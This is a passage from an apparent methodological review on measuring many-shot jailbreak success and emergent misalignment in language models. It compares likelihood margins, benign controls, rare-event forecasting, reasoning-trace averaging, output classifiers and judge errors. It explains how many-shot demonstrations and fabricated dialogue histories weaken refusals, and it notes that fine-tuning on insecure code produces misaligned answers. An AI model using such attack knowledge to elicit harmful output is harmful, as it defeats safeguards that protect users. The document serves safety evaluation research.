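Scoring refusals may work better, because they vary less than compliant answers. A researcher could add up the probabilities of the usual refusal openings and treat the remainder as the chance that the model does something else. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the remainder would be about 3.9%, based on how often it used its two stock openings. The judge found none of its answers harmful, so all of that 3.9% was refusals or harmless replies with unusual openings. An error of that size is tolerable when the remainder grows to 50%, but it would hide a rise in harmful answers from one in 100,000 to one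 in 1,000. The error would be larger for models that vary the wording of their refusals more.

Another option is to subtract the log-likelihood of a refusal from that of the harmful answer. This partly cancels out general changes in the model's confidence, but it may not cancel out changes in style. If the demonstrations teach the model to write numbered lists, a refusal written as an apologetic paragraph becomes less likely, so the difference increases even if the model refuses as often as before. Avoiding this would require a refusal with the same length and layout as the harmful answer, and few real refusals look like that.

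A matched benign control accounts for style more completely. The researcher writes a second set of prompts with harmless questions and answers, in the same format, length and writer's style, and measures how far the NLL falls on those answers. Suppose it falls by 112 nats, compared with 127.5 for the harmful answers in the invented example. The difference is 15.5 nats, which is closer to the 7.5 that came from the opening but still about twice as much. It would include the effect of any harmful vocabulary the model picked up, because harmless examples can't teach that vocabulary. Presenting the harmful answers as documents, as Liu and colleagues did, would control for vocabulary too.

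The benign control also stops working once a model has been trained on similar harmless answers, because the model's curve for those answers is then nearly flat, as in Anil and colleagues' targeted fine-tuning. Subtracting a flat curve removes nothing, so all the style the model learns from the harmful demonstrations would still count as lost safety.

#### A margin between two answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses a paired measure for a related problem. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, and asked whether the model then misbehaved on unrelated questions. Each test question has one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of the same length, chosen according to a judge's ratings. The margin is

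M = average of [ln P(misaligned answer) − ln P(aligned answer)]

Nadaf gives three reasons for preferring the margin to the judged rate of misaligned answers. First, the judge, another language model, was supposed to rate alignment from 0 to 100 but used only about ten different values, so with a cut-off at 30, the rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score. Second, the judged rates did not separate models fine-tuned on insecure code from models fine-tuned on the same code presented as teaching material, although earlier work had found a difference. Third, the margin is differentiable, so researchers can calculate how a training step will change it.

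The second reason is the weakest. Across 400 answers per model, the judged rates were 1.8–5.2% after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the teaching version, so the expected order was absent or reversed. The margin did show the expected order. The first training step on insecure code pushed it further towards misalignment than the teaching version did for 69% of the 75 groups of prompts. The rates may have been too noisy to show a real difference, or the difference in the margin may be real but have no effect on what the model writes. Preferring the margin because it gives the expected result doesn't settle which explanation is true.

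There is also evidence that the margin isn't specific to misalignment. A training step on ordinary, harmless chat moved it further towards the misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. Nadaf therefore compares conditions that share the same code. Where possible, Nadaf also reports the log-likelihood of the misaligned answers separately, because the margin can rise just because the aligned answers have become less likely. The judge's ratings confirmed the large effects. In one experiment, blocking certain internal directions during fine-tuning cut the judged rate from 27.7% to zero.

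A many-shot version would pair each harmful answer with a refusal or a safe reply of the same length. It would have the problems of both wordings. Nadaf's controls also show that a rising margin needs a comparison with harmless demonstrations before anyone attributes it to lost safety.

### Estimating rare harmful answers

Likelihoods are most useful when harmful answers are too rare to count, so the best test is whether they can predict rare events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a few hundred prompts and try to predict how dangerous the worst of tens of thousands would be. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and ask how large it is for the worst prompt in 100, in 1,000 and so on.

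They find that −ln of this worst-case probability falls roughly as a power law in the number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose this value is 20 for the worst prompt in 100 and 14 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.7, so for the worst in 100,000 it would be about 6.9, a probability of 0.1%. The formula looks like the scaling law for shots, but here the number of demonstrations stays fixed, and the probability rises because a larger set of prompts is more likely to include an unusually effective one.

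Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They fitted the law to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

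Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability in three ways, which involve the same trade-off as many-shot measurements. The probability of one fixed harmful output takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it may not reflect how likely the model is to say something useful to an attacker. The probability of a key word within that output also takes a single pass and is higher, but it applies only if someone has already supplied the text before the word. Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring how often the model gives harmful answers, but it takes far more computation. Most of their experiments used the first two measures, so much of the evidence concerns forecasts of a likelihood rather than of harmful answers in general.

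A developer could apply the same method to many-shot prompts by fixing the number of shots and drawing many different sets of demonstrations. This would also address the averaging problem, since a mean NLL is a poor guide to the few prompts that come closest to working.

Researchers can also combine likelihoods and samples in one estimate. This approach follows from Huang and colleagues' analysis, which tracks the chance that an answer will be acceptable given how it has begun. A researcher reads the probability of each opening from the model, samples continuations after each one, and has a judge assess them. Suppose the openings other than refusals have a total probability of 0.001, and 60 of 100 continuations after them are harmful. These openings then contribute about 0.0006 to the harmful-response rate. At this rate, ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 answers for a good chance of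 seeing even one harmful answer.

This estimate covers many wordings instead of one, and it still works when harmful answers are rare. However, the researcher must be able to choose how an answer begins, which requires the model's weights or an unusually open interface. Unless the researcher also samples enough answers that open with a refusal, the estimate misses those that turn harmful later.

### Long prompts, hidden reasoning and outside filters

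Adding demonstrations makes a prompt longer, and length alone might weaken refusals, perhaps because the model handles long texts less reliably. A good control would replace the harmful demonstrations with harmless filler of the same number of tokens, followed by the same final question. A second control with harmless questions and answers would separate the effect of length from the effect of seeing an assistant comply. If refusals weakened just as much with filler, the cause would be the prompt's length rather than the content of the examples.

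One result for Claude 2.0 is an accidental control of this kind. Long prompts with demonstrations only about discrimination did not produce harmful answers about deception, while more varied demonstrations did. Length alone therefore can't explain the rise in that test, though it could still contribute. Later models have context windows many times longer than that experiment's prompts. At those lengths, a likelihood curve without a filler control can't show whether the content of the demonstrations or their quantity caused the change.

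Models that reason before answering need a different calculation, which averages over the reasoning:

P(a* | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) · P(a* | prompt, r)

Here r is one reasoning trace. Suppose that 1% of traces end in a decision to comply, after which the target has an NLL of 300, and the other 99% end in a decision to refuse, after which it has an NLL of 900. The true NLL is about 305, because the rare compliant traces supply almost all of the target's probability. Averaging the NLLs instead of the probabilities would give 894.

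Even when the probabilities are averaged correctly, the estimate depends heavily on which traces are sampled. With 50 traces, there is a 61% chance that none ends in a decision to comply, and the estimate is then about 900. If exactly one does, the estimate is about 304. For these models, it is better to estimate how often the reasoning ends in a decision to comply, which again means counting sampled outcomes. A model that writes its decision as an explicit token, like the one in *ShallowDefend*, would allow a compromise, because the researcher can read off the probability of that token after each sampled assessment.

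Likelihoods also describe only the model, but users interact with a whole product, which may include separate classifiers that block suspicious prompts or harmful answers. If a model complies with 60% of harmful requests and a classifier stops 95% of the harmful answers, users receive a harmful answer to 3% of those requests. The model's token probabilities are the same with or without the classifier. A classifier might also recognise a very long prompt full of harmful exchanges more easily than a short one, in which case the risk to users could fall as the number of shots increased, even though the likelihood of a harmful response rose.

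How people access the model also matters. When Anil and colleagues wrote, chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert an invented dialogue history, so the basic attack required a programming interface. Rates that researchers sample through a company's interface may also include the effect of its filters. A rate that includes filtering and a likelihood computed from the model alone are measurements of two different systems.

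### Errors in the sampled rate

Sampling directly measures how often a model gives harmful answers, but the classifier that judges the sampled answers can make mistakes. Anil and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,000 hand-labelled answers and found it about 98% accurate. The effect of such errors depends on the true rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of refusals and misses 2% of harmful answers, a true rate of 73% appears as 72%, but a true rate of 0.4% appears as 2.4%. Their classifier must have done better on clear refusals, since it flagged under 1% of Claude 2.0's answers at 1 shot. But a figure such as 0.4% probably comes from a single flagged answer, which could be a mistake.

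Two reasonable judges can also produce rates that differ by several percentage points. For the HarmBench replication, the researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with the benchmark's own labels on 200,000 answers and found that they agreed on 91%. In 77% of the disagreements, only HarmBench had labelled the answer harmful, so its labels would give a rate about five percentage points higher. After reading many of these cases, the researchers thought GPT-4 was more often right. Such a difference hardly matters when a rate rises from near zero to 31%, but it could hide the effect of a modest defence or be mistaken for it.

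Some of the error comes from forcing every answer into two categories. The Italian study counted nonsense as safe. Nadaf's protocol avoids this by requiring a misaligned answer to score at least 50 out of 100 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The coherence requirement adds a second arbitrary threshold, and small changes in either threshold can move the rate without any change in the answers.

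A large number of answers can also make a rate look more precise than it is. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so fifty answers to each of eight questions provide less information than 400 independent observations would. Nadaf therefore treats the question as the unit of analysis.

The method of choosing tokens can also make the observed behaviour jump when the model changes gradually. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* judged replies generated by always choosing the most probable next token. If the only possible openings are a compliant one and a refusal, this method never produces the compliant one as its probability rises from 1% to 49%, but always produces it at 51%. Random sampling would show the gradual rise, and so would the likelihood of the compliant opening.
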